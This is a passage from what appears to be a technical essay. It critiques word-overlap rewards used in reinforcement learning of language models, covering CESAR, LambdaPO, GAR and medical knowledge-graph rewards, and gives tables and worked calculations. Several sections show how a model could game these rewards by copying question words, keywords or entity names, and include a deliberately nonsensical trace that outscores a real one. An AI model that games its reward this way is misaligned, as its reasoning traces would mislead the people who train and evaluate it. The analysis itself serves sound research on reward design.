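| The answer and 3 other words from the question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The same 4 words and 4 new ones | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| The same 4 words and 12 new ones | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| The same 4 words and 28 new ones | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| The whole question with its options | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
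| The whole question with its options and 16 new words | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A new word can never raise the score, because it matches nothing and makes the trace larger. Each new word lowers any answer term above zero once the trace is at least as large as the answer, and also lowers the question term once the trace is larger than the question.

This is a particular problem for audio, because the question often doesn't describe what the model hears. When CESAR identified laughter, its trace described sharp, rhythmic vocal bursts and compared their pitch and cadence with the sounds of crying, coughing and yawning. That trace scores 0.29. A trace containing only "the sound is a person laughing" would score 0.97, even though it gives no reason for the conclusion.

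If Fan and colleagues normalised the consistency reward by halving it, every score here would halve and the traces would stay in the same order.

### Traces that a word count confuses

Negation has little or no effect on the score. In the question about the speaker, the base model wrote that the options did not include "man", although they did. That trace gets an answer term of 1/11 with the answer "robot", and it would get the same with "man". If the model had correctly written that the options do include "man", the score would still be the same, because the formula leaves out the word "not". Counting "not" as a concept would lower the false version's score by less than 0.04, and only because the trace would be one word longer. A true statement containing "not" would get the same reduction.

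Word order has no effect. The four options in the question about the order of sounds list a light switch clicking, boiling water, a doorbell ringing and a clock ticking in different sequences, so they all contain the same nine words. CESAR's trace gives the right sequence and has an answer term of 0.41, but the term would be the same with any of the other three answers. Similarly, "the dog barked because the driver braked" and "the driver braked because the dog barked" contain the same words, so by this measure a trace that supports one agrees perfectly with an answer that states the other. ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, would distinguish them, but it could also give a lower score to a trace that states the right cause and effect in a different order from the option.

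Synonyms cause the opposite error, a low score for a good trace. "Soldiers file past while brass players and drummers keep time" would strongly support the military parade, but it scores zero because it shares no content word with the question or any option. A synonym list might match "soldiers" with "military", but it would be unlikely to connect brass players and drummers with a marching band.

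The reworded training questions add to the problem. Fan and colleagues reworded them to stop the model from learning superficial patterns in the text, but the question term gives a higher score to whichever trace repeats the question's wording. For example, a template turns a question about the main sources of sound in a video into one about the option with the highest occurrence frequency. The options are a motorboat, a bus, a train and a truck. Suppose the right answer is the motorboat. The trace "the main sound is a motorboat" scores 0.71 on the original question and 0.44 on the reworded one. "The motorboat has the highest occurrence frequency" scores 0.33 on the original and 0.76 on the reworded one.

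Eliminating options is a sound way to reason, and the paper's keyword reward encourages it, but the answer term can't distinguish between the options when the trace names them all. For the question about a famous person associated with an animal, CESAR chose Ernest Hemingway because of his cats and then ruled out George Orwell, Charles Dickens and Charles Darwin. The trace includes all four names in full, so each answer would score 2/19, or 0.11. In the laughter example, all four answers would score 0.06.

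A trace can also score well without making sense. An example for the laughter question is "Since the audio is yawning, the crying event is taking the place of coughing, and therefore the sound is a person laughing." It uses all ten content words of the question and options, and its only other content word is "therefore". It scores 1.09, against a maximum of 1.20 for that question and 0.29 for CESAR's real trace. It also contains four entries from the paper's keyword lists ("since", "therefore", "audio" and "sound"), about as many as the real trace, and it is less than half as long, so it does better on the length penalty. If the right answer followed it, it would probably get a higher total reward than the real trace, which the paper presents as a model of grounded analysis.

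### Whether training would lead to such traces

A high score for nonsense matters only if training would push a model towards it. The main safeguard in CESAR is the accuracy reward, which has five times the weight of the other parts. It strongly discourages the model from changing a right answer just to match its trace. It also protects useful reasoning, as long as the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. If a copied trace leads to more wrong answers, the model loses five points for each one.

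Under the word list above, CESAR's traces in the six pairs average 0.53, and the maximum for those questions averages 1.24, so switching to copying would gain roughly 0.7 points per output. A right answer earns five points. Leaving aside the keyword and length rewards, copying would therefore raise the expected reward on any question where it lowered the chance of a right answer by less than about 14 percentage points.

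On MMAU Test-mini, CESAR's accuracy is only 3.4 points lower without reasoning, so if a copied trace were no more useful than no trace, copying would lose about 0.17 points of accuracy reward on average. Even if Fan and colleagues halved the consistency reward, the gain of 0.36 would be twice that loss. These figures come from test questions and a handful of traces, and copying the options might affect accuracy differently from writing nothing. But they suggest that giving accuracy a weight of five discourages copying less than it seems to.

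The safeguard disappears when the model can answer correctly whatever trace it writes first. If all eight outputs in a group are right, the five points for accuracy cancel out and only the other rewards matter. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time will produce such a group about two times in three. Raising the accuracy weight to 10 or 100 would make no difference to those groups. In a group with some wrong answers, the accuracy reward still counts, but if the answer doesn't depend on the trace, this reward adds noise and favours no kind of trace on average. The overlap score still pushes the model in a consistent direction.

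When all eight answers are wrong, the accuracy reward cancels in the same way. The answer term then favours traces that share words with those wrong answers. That might be desirable if the only aim is for the trace and answer to agree, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

Rewarding accuracy alone also doesn't require a model to derive its answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on difficult science questions, conjectures that training on final answers encourages models to guess a solution and then verify it. Such training gives the same reward whether the model finds an answer by search or derives it, and guessing is always better than giving up. The study doesn't claim to show that this training causes the behaviour, but it proposes a controlled experiment to test this. It suggests penalising faulty processes during training. CESAR has the same aim, but an overlap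 score can't identify the faulty process.

The keyword and length rewards offer a different kind of protection by changing which trace gets the highest total reward. The length penalty subtracts about 0.004 points per token. In the parade example, copying the answer takes seven words and copying the question with all its options takes 36, so at one token per word the longer copy loses about 0.11 more. This discourages copying the whole question, but it also makes copying the answer alone more attractive.

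The keyword reward favours adding words that lower the consistency score. In the example with a = 1 and q = 16, adding five keywords to the bare answer lowers its consistency score from 1.06 to 0.23. Adding the same five to a copy of the whole question lowers that copy's score only to 0.81. As printed, the formula gives a full point for each logical or structural keyword, which would easily outweigh either loss. A model optimised for all three rewards would thus tend to repeat the words of the question, joined by "since", "therefore" and "considering the options". The normalisation that Fan and colleagues mention could reduce the influence of the keyword reward, but the reward would still not depend on whether the reasoning was valid.

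*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that every component added to shape a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. An added component can also remove one kind of exploitation, as the length penalty did in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) after a word-matching reward had led the model to list more and more emotion words. But none of CESAR's three process rewards measures whether the trace supports its answer, and the accuracy reward does not make up for that when the model can answer without reasoning.

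CESAR's published traces are the best evidence against copying. They are readable sentences with observations that are not in the question, and they score well below the maximum. At least in these examples, CESAR did not learn to fill its traces with the question's words. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and a penalty discourages drift from the reference model, so training may never have produced the highest-scoring traces or may have ended long before it favoured them.

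Some of CESAR's traces list all the options, which the question term rewards. But the base model listed them in an identical sentence before any training with this reward, so the habit is not evidence that CESAR was exploiting the formula. Fan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate good reasoning, so copying could be more common in other traces.

CESAR is more accurate with reasoning than without it, which also suggests that its traces are not empty, assuming a trace of copied text helps no more than having no trace. But this evidence comes only from questions where reasoning changed the result. On questions the model gets right either way, it could copy the options into every trace without changing its accuracy.

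## Whether an overlap score steadies training: LambdaPO and group-relative rewards

An overlap score that sometimes ranks bad reasoning above good could still be worth using if it made training steadier than a learned judge would. The argument is that a word count always gives the same text the same score, so the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network, should have less random variation.

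Fan and colleagues don't make this argument for CESAR. They give no reason for choosing overlap over a judge and report no comparison between the two. They say putting the rewards on a common scale made the weights easier to balance, and they credit stability to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their plot of one training run, accuracy rises for about 6,000 steps without collapsing, and they take this as evidence for the whole set of rewards. They don't show the same plot for a version without the consistency reward.

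### How a reward enters the update

Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the update for output oᵢ to question q is proportional to

Aᵢ · ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

The second factor is the gradient of the output's log-probability, the change to the network that would most quickly make the output more likely. GRPO differentiates this probability but not the reward, so the overlap score affects the update only through the advantage Aᵢ, a number that sets the direction and size of the change.

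The jumps in an overlap score therefore cause no difficulty, just as they cause none in BLEU rewards. "Stable gradients" can only mean that the advantage Aᵢ varies less for reasons unrelated to output quality. Whether it does depends on how far the score is repeatable, is bounded, gives partial credit, and stays fixed while the policy changes.

A word count gives the same trace the same score every time, but a language-model judge that samples its verdict might give it 6 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next. Developers can remove most of this variation by making the judge always choose its most likely word, and a reward model that outputs a single number doesn't sample at all.

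Repeatability is also of limited use, because the policy seldom writes the same trace twice. Giving similar scores to traces with the same reasoning matters more, and overlap does this badly. In the motorboat example, two traces that gave the same answer scored 0.71 and 0.33. Score differences caused by wording can disturb the update much as a judge's random errors do.

A bounded score limits how much one odd output can change the update. If a score lies between 0 and 1, the most it can add to an advantage in a group of eight is 0.875, when one output scores 1 and the others score 0. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 is bounded too, but many reward models output numbers with no fixed limits. This difference is unimportant in the original version of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation caps every advantage in a group of eight at √7, or about 2.65, however large the reward.

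The overlap formula stays fixed throughout training, as does a judge that developers don't retrain. A fixed judge may become less accurate as the policy's outputs grow less like the texts the judge learned from. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, make this objection to process reward models trained in advance, without measuring the effect. Retraining the judge, as *RIVAL* did for translation, changes how outputs are scored while the policy is still learning. The overlap formula never needs retraining, but its score can also become a worse measure of good reasoning once the policy learns which words raise it.

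### When every output gets the same reward

The clearest benefit of overlap is that it gives a graded score. Many judges do too, but a right-or-wrong check does not. If a share p of the outputs in a group is correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the original GRPO formula gives every correct output an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and every wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the results for a group of eight.

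| Right answers | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

Every right output in a group gets the same advantage, which shrinks to zero as the policy improves.

Zheng and colleagues address this with Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), which compares each correct output with an expert's written solution without comparing their words.

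1. The policy writes 16 outputs to a mathematics problem, and an answer check identifies the correct ones.
2. For each correct output, a program measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each internal value that feeds its last layer. It multiplies each sensitivity by the value itself and averages the results over the text, which gives one list of numbers per output.
3. The program does the same for the expert's solution, which comes with the training data.
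4. It measures how closely each output's list aligns with the expert's, and subtracts the average alignment of the correct outputs.
5. A correct output with above-average alignment earns half the difference on top of its reward of 1. The other correct outputs earn just 1, and wrong outputs earn nothing.

The hypothesis is that similar reasoning produces similar lists even when the wording differs. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, GAR raised single-attempt accuracy from 6.99% to 8.14% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, and from 8.00% to 9.17% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These averages over ten runs are decent evidence that a graded score can help by separating correct outputs from one another, but they don't show that a word count would do the same.

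GAR also favours the expert's method over other valid ones, a weakness that any comparison with a single reference solution is likely to share. On six training problems, correct outputs that used the expert's method had an average alignment of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for correct outputs that used another method. Zheng and colleagues take this difference as proof that the score detects the method of reasoning.

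### How small differences in wording become large advantages

A graded score separates outputs even when the differences between them are trivial. Suppose that all eight outputs in a group are correct and that their overlap scores run from 0.10 to 0.20. In traces of 30 concepts, those scores mean three to six shared words. The next table shows the advantages for this group and for a second group with the same overlap scores but only four correct answers. A correct answer earns 5 points, as in CESAR, and the other parts of the reward are the same for every output.

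| Overlap | All eight right: mean subtracted | All eight right: also divided | Answer in mixed group | Mixed group: mean subtracted | Mixed group: also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | −1.47 | right | +2.45 | +0.98 |
| 0.11 | −0.04 | −1.18 | wrong | −2.54 | −1.02 |
| 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.59 | right | +2.48 | +0.99 |
| 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.29 | wrong | −2.51 | −1.01 |
| 0.16 | +0.01 | +0.29 | right | +2.51 | +1.01 |
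| 0.17 | +0.02 | +0.59 | wrong | −2.48 | −0.99 |
| 0.19 | +0.04 | +1.18 | right | +2.54 | +1.02 |
| 0.20 | +0.05 | +1.47 | wrong | −2.45 | −0.98 |

Subtracting only the mean, as CESAR does, keeps the advantages in the all-correct group within 0.05 of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.034, raises their typical size to one. Even scores between 0.150 and 0.151, spaced the same way, would produce the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The policy would then respond to a few shared words as strongly as to right and wrong answers in the mixed group.

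In the mixed group, the standard deviation is about 2.5 because the answers differ, so dividing by it shrinks the effect of overlap. The same difference in overlap therefore counts about 74 times as much when all the answers are right. A single weight set for the overlap reward thus becomes a different weight for each question, and it is highest on questions where accuracy can't offset errors in the overlap score.

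CESAR avoids this by leaving out the division, although Fan and colleagues don't explain why. In a batch of 32 questions, the advantages in one mixed group like this total about 20, ignoring signs, compared with 7.4 for 31 all-correct groups combined. But the protection is incomplete because CESAR's optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates according to their recent size. If almost every group were all correct late in training, AdamW could gradually enlarge the small updates that overlap produces.

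The division also undermines a guarantee that Zheng and colleagues give for GAR. They prove that the alignment bonus never lowers a correct output's reward and conclude that it never penalises a correct output compared with training on answers alone. But GRPO compares rewards within the group. If the eight scores in the table were alignments, the four correct outputs below the average would each have an advantage of −0.80, whereas training on answers alone would give them zero. GAR would therefore make those four outputs less likely.

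### LambdaPO

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, also wanted a graded reward. They point out that a right-or-wrong check can't distinguish a solution that fails at the last step from complete nonsense. Their reward is

R = R_accuracy + λ·R_format + β·R_overlap

where λ and β are weights and R_overlap is the ROUGE-L F score between the output and the reference solution. Unlike CESAR's reward, this one uses a stored solution that the policy can't change. Wrong outputs can earn the overlap reward too, so it still separates outputs when the whole group is wrong.

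The larger change is to the advantage. For each question, the algorithm takes these steps.

1. The policy writes a group of G outputs, with G = 8 in the experiments.
2. A program computes each output's reward, Rᵢ, and the log-probability that the policy gives to the whole output, sᵢ.
3. For each pair of outputs, it multiplies the difference in reward by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on which output the policy finds more probable.
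4. It averages these products to get the advantage:

Aᵢ = 1/(G − 1) · Σⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) · σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ)

5. The advantage enters the same clipped update that GRPO uses.

Here σ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 when the two outputs are equally probable and approaches 1 when output i is much more probable. The temperature τ sets how sharply σ changes.

Yuan and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information by comparing each output with the group's average instead of with every other output. But comparing pairs doesn't recover any information by itself, and only the weights add anything new. If every weight were 0.5, the formula for a group of eight would reduce to 4/7 × (Rᵢ − the group's mean), which is proportional to GRPO's advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation.

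Suppose two outputs have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. If they are equally probable, this pair adds 0.5 to the better output's total and subtracts 0.5 from the worse one's. If the better output is far more probable, the pair adds 1 to its total and leaves the other unchanged. If the worse output is far more probable, the pair subtracts 1 from its total and leaves the other unchanged. So an output that closely follows the reference gets little credit for the overlap if the policy gives it a low probability.

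The paper claims that a pair contributes less once the policy favours the better output, but under the formula that is when the better output's weight is highest. The weights may also be cruder than the team intended. Log-probabilities of outputs thousands of tokens long can differ by hundreds, which would make nearly every weight close to 0 or 1 at the temperatures they tested.

Yuan and colleagues trained three small open models on mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

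| Model | Before this training | GRPO | LambdaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (τ = 1) | 50.86 | 51.42 | 52.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.18 | 75.40 | 76.49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.08 | 55.35 | 56.38 |

LambdaPO scores 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO. Yuan and colleagues give no error ranges, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on one exam adds 0.8 points to the average. On Qwen3-1.7B, changing only the temperature moved the average between 51.38 and 53.03, a larger difference than any of these gains. Yuan and colleagues say that LambdaPO is better on every task, but Phi-4-mini scored 47.71% on the 2024 AIME with LambdaPO and 48.33% with GRPO.

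It is unclear how much of the gain came from overlap. Yuan and colleagues ran an ablation of the overlap reward, but in the text they report only "a distinct performance gain on the AIME benchmark", without giving its size. They also don't state the weight β or make clear whether the GRPO baseline received the overlap reward. They say the comparison isolates the pairwise advantage, which would require both methods to have the same reward, but they also present overlap as one of LambdaPO's two additions to GRPO.

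The evidence on stability also doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap reward. In training runs of 1,800 steps, the GRPO baseline's accuracy reward fell almost to zero after step 1,200, while LambdaPO's held up. Yuan and colleagues credit the pairwise advantage, not the overlap reward, but if the baseline had no overlap reward, either change could explain the difference. CESAR also compared outputs with a group average and trained for more than three times as many steps without collapsing, so this method doesn't inevitably cause the failure. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

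Overlap might have steadied training by shortening the outputs. ROUGE-L's F score equals twice the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the combined length of the two texts. If a reference solution has 400 tokens, an output of 4,000 tokens can score at most 0.18 and one of 8,000 tokens at most 0.10. Long outputs probably contain most of the reference's common words in the same order, so the score may depend more on length than on reasoning.

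Yuan and colleagues illustrate LambdaPO's benefit with a geometry problem that the LambdaPO model solved in about 4,000 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote about 8,000 without reaching an answer. They attribute the improvement to the pairwise advantage, but a ROUGE-L reward would also favour the shorter output. Replacing ROUGE-L with a simple length penalty would show whether the words of the reference solution mattered.

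### What a judge would cost

A stronger argument for using overlap instead of a judge is that it takes less compute. CESAR's training took about 6,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight outputs per question, or roughly 1.5 million outputs (an eighth of that if the batch size of 32 counts outputs rather than questions). Allowing a generous tenth of a millisecond per output, one ordinary processor could count the shared words in all of them in less than three minutes.

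A judge would have to read all 1.5 million outputs. CESAR takes 4.47 seconds to answer a question on one Nvidia H200 processor. At that speed, a judge of the same size would need about 1,900 processor-hours, nearly four times the 490 that the whole training run used. Judging many traces at once would be much faster. The training run averaged only about 1.15 processor-seconds per output, including the time spent writing the output and updating the model. A judge of similar size that handled many traces at once might therefore add up to another 490 processor-hours, and less if it read only the text and not the recording.

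Zheng and colleagues report measurements for an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 outputs per question. GAR made each training step 8.3% longer, while Grad2Reward, which computes gradients through a judge for each item on a scoring list, made it 43.7% longer. A judge that only gave a verdict would probably take less time, since gradients account for much of the computation. These overheads are much smaller than the 48-fold difference in speed between BLEU and a reward model because scoring is only part of a training step.

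Fan and colleagues say that generating several outputs per question already makes their method take a lot of compute for groups with little hardware. They don't give this as their reason for counting words, but it would be a sensible one. A developer could also limit the compute a judge uses by running it only on correct outputs, as GAR does with its alignment score.

### Noise and bias

An overlap score is repeatable, so it avoids a judge's random errors, but in many groups those errors matter little. Suppose a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a group where four right answers earn 5 points each and four wrong answers earn 0, the accuracy reward alone has a standard deviation of 2.5. Adding the judge's errors raises the standard deviation of the total reward only to about 2.52.

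When every output in a group is correct, accuracy no longer distinguishes them, so the same errors could decide which ones the update reinforces. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those errors. Repeatability is most useful in such a group, but so is ranking the traces correctly.

The question about laughter shows the difference between random error and bias. CESAR's real trace had an overlap score of 0.29, and the nonsense sentence scored 1.09. Suppose a judge gives the real trace 0.7 on average and the nonsense 0.5, with a random error of 0.3 on each score.

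| | Word overlap | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the real trace | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Chance of preferring the nonsense in one comparison | 100% | 32% |
| Chance of preferring it on average over 100 comparisons | 100% | about 1 in a million |

The judge is wrong in nearly a third of single comparisons, but its errors are random and largely cancel out over many updates. The overlap score is wrong in the same direction every time, so more training strengthens the mistake. A developer can reduce the judge's random errors by averaging several verdicts on each trace, though this takes more compute and wouldn't correct a biased judge that consistently preferred nonsense. Counting the words again would give the same ranking, so the overlap score's repeatability is an advantage only when that ranking is right.

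## Overlap with a reference text: medical questions and emotion labels

A reward can get that ranking right more often by comparing the trace or the answer with a stored correct text, as LambdaPO does with worked solutions. This comparison adds outside information about what is correct, which CESAR's answer term lacks.

*AffectGPT-RL* tried both kinds of comparison on the task of naming a person's emotions in a video clip. A language model first picks out the emotion words in the trace. The "alignment reward", which resembles CESAR's answer term, is the Jaccard similarity between these words and the emotion words in the trained model's own answer, after a program merges synonyms. A second reward scores the trace's emotion words against labels written by human annotators.

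Used alone, the comparison with human labels raised accuracy about as much as scoring the answer directly did. The alignment reward alone left accuracy no better than it was without reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to traces and answers already agreeing after the first stage of training. A reward with no information about the right answer is unlikely to raise accuracy by itself, so this result doesn't show that it would be useless alongside an accuracy reward, as in CESAR. All five of the team's rewards together did worse than accuracy and format alone, but that result doesn't isolate the alignment reward's effect.

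Someone has to write or generate a reference for every training question. As with GAR's expert solutions, a sound trace can also lose credit if it takes a different route from the reference. For the train journey from 14:10 to 15:40, if the reference adds 60 minutes and 30 minutes, a trace that subtracts one clock time from the other would get little credit.

### Paths through a medical knowledge graph

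A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of entities, such as diseases and drugs, joined by labelled links such as "may treat". A path along several links forms a chain of facts, which can serve as an outline for reasoning. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, built a reward from such paths to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and also tried a plain Jaccard reward.

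1. They took 24,660 multiple-choice questions generated from the Unified Medical Language System, a large biomedical graph. Each question comes with a path of one to three links and a reasoning trace distilled from a larger language model.
2. They trained the model to imitate the traces and answers for 19,660 of these questions.
3. They applied GRPO to the other 5,000, with only two outputs per question.
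4. They tested the model on 3,675 new questions with paths of two to five links.

The Jaccard reward is the Jaccard similarity between the tokens of the model's trace and those of the distilled trace, multiplied by φ, a penalty for repetitive writing. Repetition doesn't change the similarity, so the penalty is needed to lower the reward for repetitive traces.

The path reward compares the trace's distinct tokens, M, with those of the path, P:

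R_path = min(1.2 × |M ∩ P| / |P| + 0.3 × b, 1.5) × φ

The value of b is 1 if the trace matches at least two of the path's entities and 0 otherwise. A trace that mentions every entity on the path therefore earns 1.5. In the final version, a right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. A wrong answer with a complete path thus earns 0.5 in total, more than the 0.1 for a right answer whose trace matches nothing. But two traces about the same question will seldom differ that much, so the right answer will usually earn the higher reward.

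Kansal and Jha point out that the Jaccard reward encourages a model to mention the right medical entities without verifying the connections between them. The same is true of their path reward. The paper's short summary of the algorithm describes extracting facts from the trace and checking them against the path, but the published formula only counts matches, and the project page reads "we just compare tokens". The formula would match the same two entities in "oxandrolone is dangerous in pregnancy" and "oxandrolone is safe in pregnancy".

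The path reward has an advantage over copying-based scores because the policy never sees the path and has to supply the intermediate entities from its own knowledge. The reward also gives no credit for imitating the style of a reference trace. But it protects only weakly against copying when the path is short. If a one-link path joins a disease in the question to a drug in the right option, a trace that copies the question and all its options earns the full 1.5.

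Extra entities also don't lower the score, because the formula divides only by the size of the path. A policy could list ten drugs to raise its chance of naming the one on the path. Under the Jaccard reward, each unmatched name would lower the score.

A path can be only loosely connected to sound reasoning, as one of the paper's sample outputs shows. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, has trouble eating during chemotherapy, and the question is what matters most in choosing a treatment to restore her nutrition and muscle. The correct answer is the risk that anabolic steroids would harm an unborn child. The printed path runs from Ewing's sarcoma through brain neoplasms, hydroxycarbamide (a cancer drug) and pregnancy to oxandrolone (an anabolic steroid).

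The model chose the right option, but neither its trace nor the question mentions brain neoplasms or hydroxycarbamide. The trace covers three of those five entities, so it would score 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.02 before any repetition penalty. Inserting the two missing names would raise the score to 1.5 without improving the argument. The trace also contains the false claim that the 17-year-old patient is "not yet of childbearing age", an error that counting entities can't detect. The paper presents this output as an example of combining several single facts into a five-link solution, but the trace skips the middle of the path.

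### What the path and Jaccard rewards did to accuracy

Kansal and Jha first applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without the imitation stage. The model scored 64.98% before training. Every run included a reward for correct answers, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | 5,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 24,660 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 69.36 | 67.56 | 70.18 |
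| Correctness and Jaccard | 68.03 | 65.74 | 65.77 |
| Correctness and path | 67.51 | 64.24 | 68.41 |

Both overlap rewards lowered accuracy at every size compared with correctness alone. The Jaccard reward did better than the path reward with 5,000 and 10,000 questions, and worse with 24,660. Kansal and Jha conclude that the Jaccard reward is less effective, but these figures support that ranking only at the largest size. They also conclude that rewards of this type are prone to reward hacking and imitation of style. Training took about 12, 24 and 65 hours at the three sizes with each of the three rewards, so counting words added no noticeable time.

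The case for the path reward rests on the runs that began with imitation, again with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.86 |
| Then path reward only | 79.29 |
| Then correctness, normal version | 79.46 |
| Then correctness, with wrong answers penalised | 79.54 |
| Then path and normal correctness | 68.03 |
| Then path and penalised correctness | 82.20 |
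| Then all rewards together | 55.21 |

The path reward alone almost matched the reward for correct answers, which is good evidence that the path carries useful information. Adding it to the penalised correctness reward raised accuracy by another 2.7 points, or about 98 questions, but adding it to the normal correctness reward lowered accuracy by 11.4 points.

Kansal and Jha attribute this contrast to the penalty for wrong answers, but that is hard to accept given how GRPO works. Only the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers affects training, and that gap is 1.1 in the penalised version. If the normal version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as usual, its gap is 1.0. The two rewards should therefore train nearly identical models. Without the path reward they did, with scores of 79.54% and 79.46%, but with it the scores are 14 points apart. Either the runs differed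 in some other way or training with the path reward varies a lot between runs. In both cases, a gain of 2.7 points between single runs is weak evidence.

The small groups, with only two outputs each, may have contributed. If Kansal and Jha kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then when both outputs were right or both were wrong, one extra match with the path counted as much as a right answer did when only one output was right.

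After imitation, the Jaccard reward appears only in the run with all the rewards, which ended 15.7 points below where it started. That run also included a "thinking quality" score much like CESAR's keyword reward. Half of the score depends on writing more than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. Kansal and Jha found that this score often led to reward hacking. CESAR also combined overlap with keywords and didn't collapse, but it sampled eight outputs per question and gave accuracy five times the weight of its other rewards.

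The main model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for a version trained only by imitation. Its lead was 7.5 points on questions with four links and 11.1 on those with five, although no training question had more than three. The paper credits the path reward with teaching the model to combine facts. But rewarding correctness alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points that the smaller model gained from reinforcement learning, so it may explain much of this lead too. Comparing the two 8-billion-parameter models on four- and five-link questions would help show whether it does.

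*One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, applied the same recipe to a graph of chemical facts. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on three-link questions from 52.1% to 70.4% after training on shorter questions. That run also combined the path reward with a correctness reward, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

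A reward can score the links between concepts if a program first extracts them from the trace. In *Lung-R1*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose lung disease from patient records, using a graph with 164,308 links. One part of their reward is the share of reasoning steps that have a valid relation type and run in the right direction, so a trace that called a disease a symptom of a cough would lose credit. Another part is the share of medical claims that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support.

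This answers the objection to counting entities, but it gives up the simplicity of a word count. Zeng and colleagues use prompts to extract what the reward scores, so the reward's accuracy depends on the extraction as well as on the graph. The shares also leave a loophole, because a trace consisting of one valid step scores as high as a trace of ten. And a relation can be valid in general without applying to the patient. Pneumonia causes coughs, but this patient's cough may have another cause.

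### Short answers and long references

A reward that compares only the final answer with a reference leaves the reasoning trace unconstrained, but it can still penalise a right answer for its wording. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on several kinds of medical question. They first tried BLEU as the reward for questions with free-text answers. One reference is a 20-word sentence about the weight of a fetus relative to its placenta, ending "typically about 6:1". The model answered "6:01", and BLEU gave it 0.01.

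The low score comes mainly from BLEU's brevity penalty rather than the stray zero. If "6:1" counts as one word, the penalty for a one-word answer to a 20-word reference is exp(1 − 20), or about 0.000000006, so even the correct ratio would have scored close to zero. Training on BLEU collapsed once the model stopped finding outputs with higher scores.

Zhang and colleagues replaced BLEU with exact match, ROUGE-L or the average of the two. Exact match usually gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for any others, but they describe theirs as a continuous score based on matching words. ROUGE-L alone would still have given the answer about the placenta a low score, because even a correctly written "6:1" matches only one of the reference's 20 words and scores about 0.10.

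They then gave each answer a reward of +1 if its score passed a threshold and −1 if it didn't. The thresholds were 40 out of 100 for ROUGE-L, 50 for the average and 70 for exact match. They had included ROUGE-L to give near misses a softer reward, but the threshold removes most of that benefit, because averages of 51 and 95 both get +1 and averages of 10 and 49 both get −1.

The next table compares the three rewards on the 3-billion-parameter model. The columns give its scores on new free-text questions.

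| Reward during training | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of the two | 39.69 | 69.80 |

Training on exact match produced almost the same exact-match score as training on ROUGE-L, but a much lower ROUGE-L score. According to the paper, the exact-match reward made the model overfit to a few questions with short reference answers. Training on the average of the two measures gave the best balance, scoring eight points higher on exact match than training on ROUGE-L and less than a point lower on ROUGE-L. Each reward had its own threshold, so the differences could reflect either the choice of measure or how strict the threshold was. Setting the thresholds so that all three rewards pass the same share of answers would separate the two effects.

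These scores also use the same measures as the rewards, so they can't show whether the answers became medically better. One comparison suggests that much of the improvement was in phrasing. The small trained model scored 39.69 on ROUGE-L, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.45. But on the multiple-choice questions, where phrasing doesn't matter, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.64% and the small model 31.48%.

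In *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the length problem by using short references, about five tokens on average. Their model answers questions about medical images. Its reward for free-text answers gives 70% of the weight to single-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE and 30% to BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning.

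Short references created a different problem, because two correct answers can share no words. In one dataset, the reference for "How was the image taken?" is "CT" for some images and "axial" for others, though either could correctly describe the same scan. Rui and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite questions to ask for the level of detail in the reference. Their reward takes little computation, but a large model must first prepare the texts it depends on.

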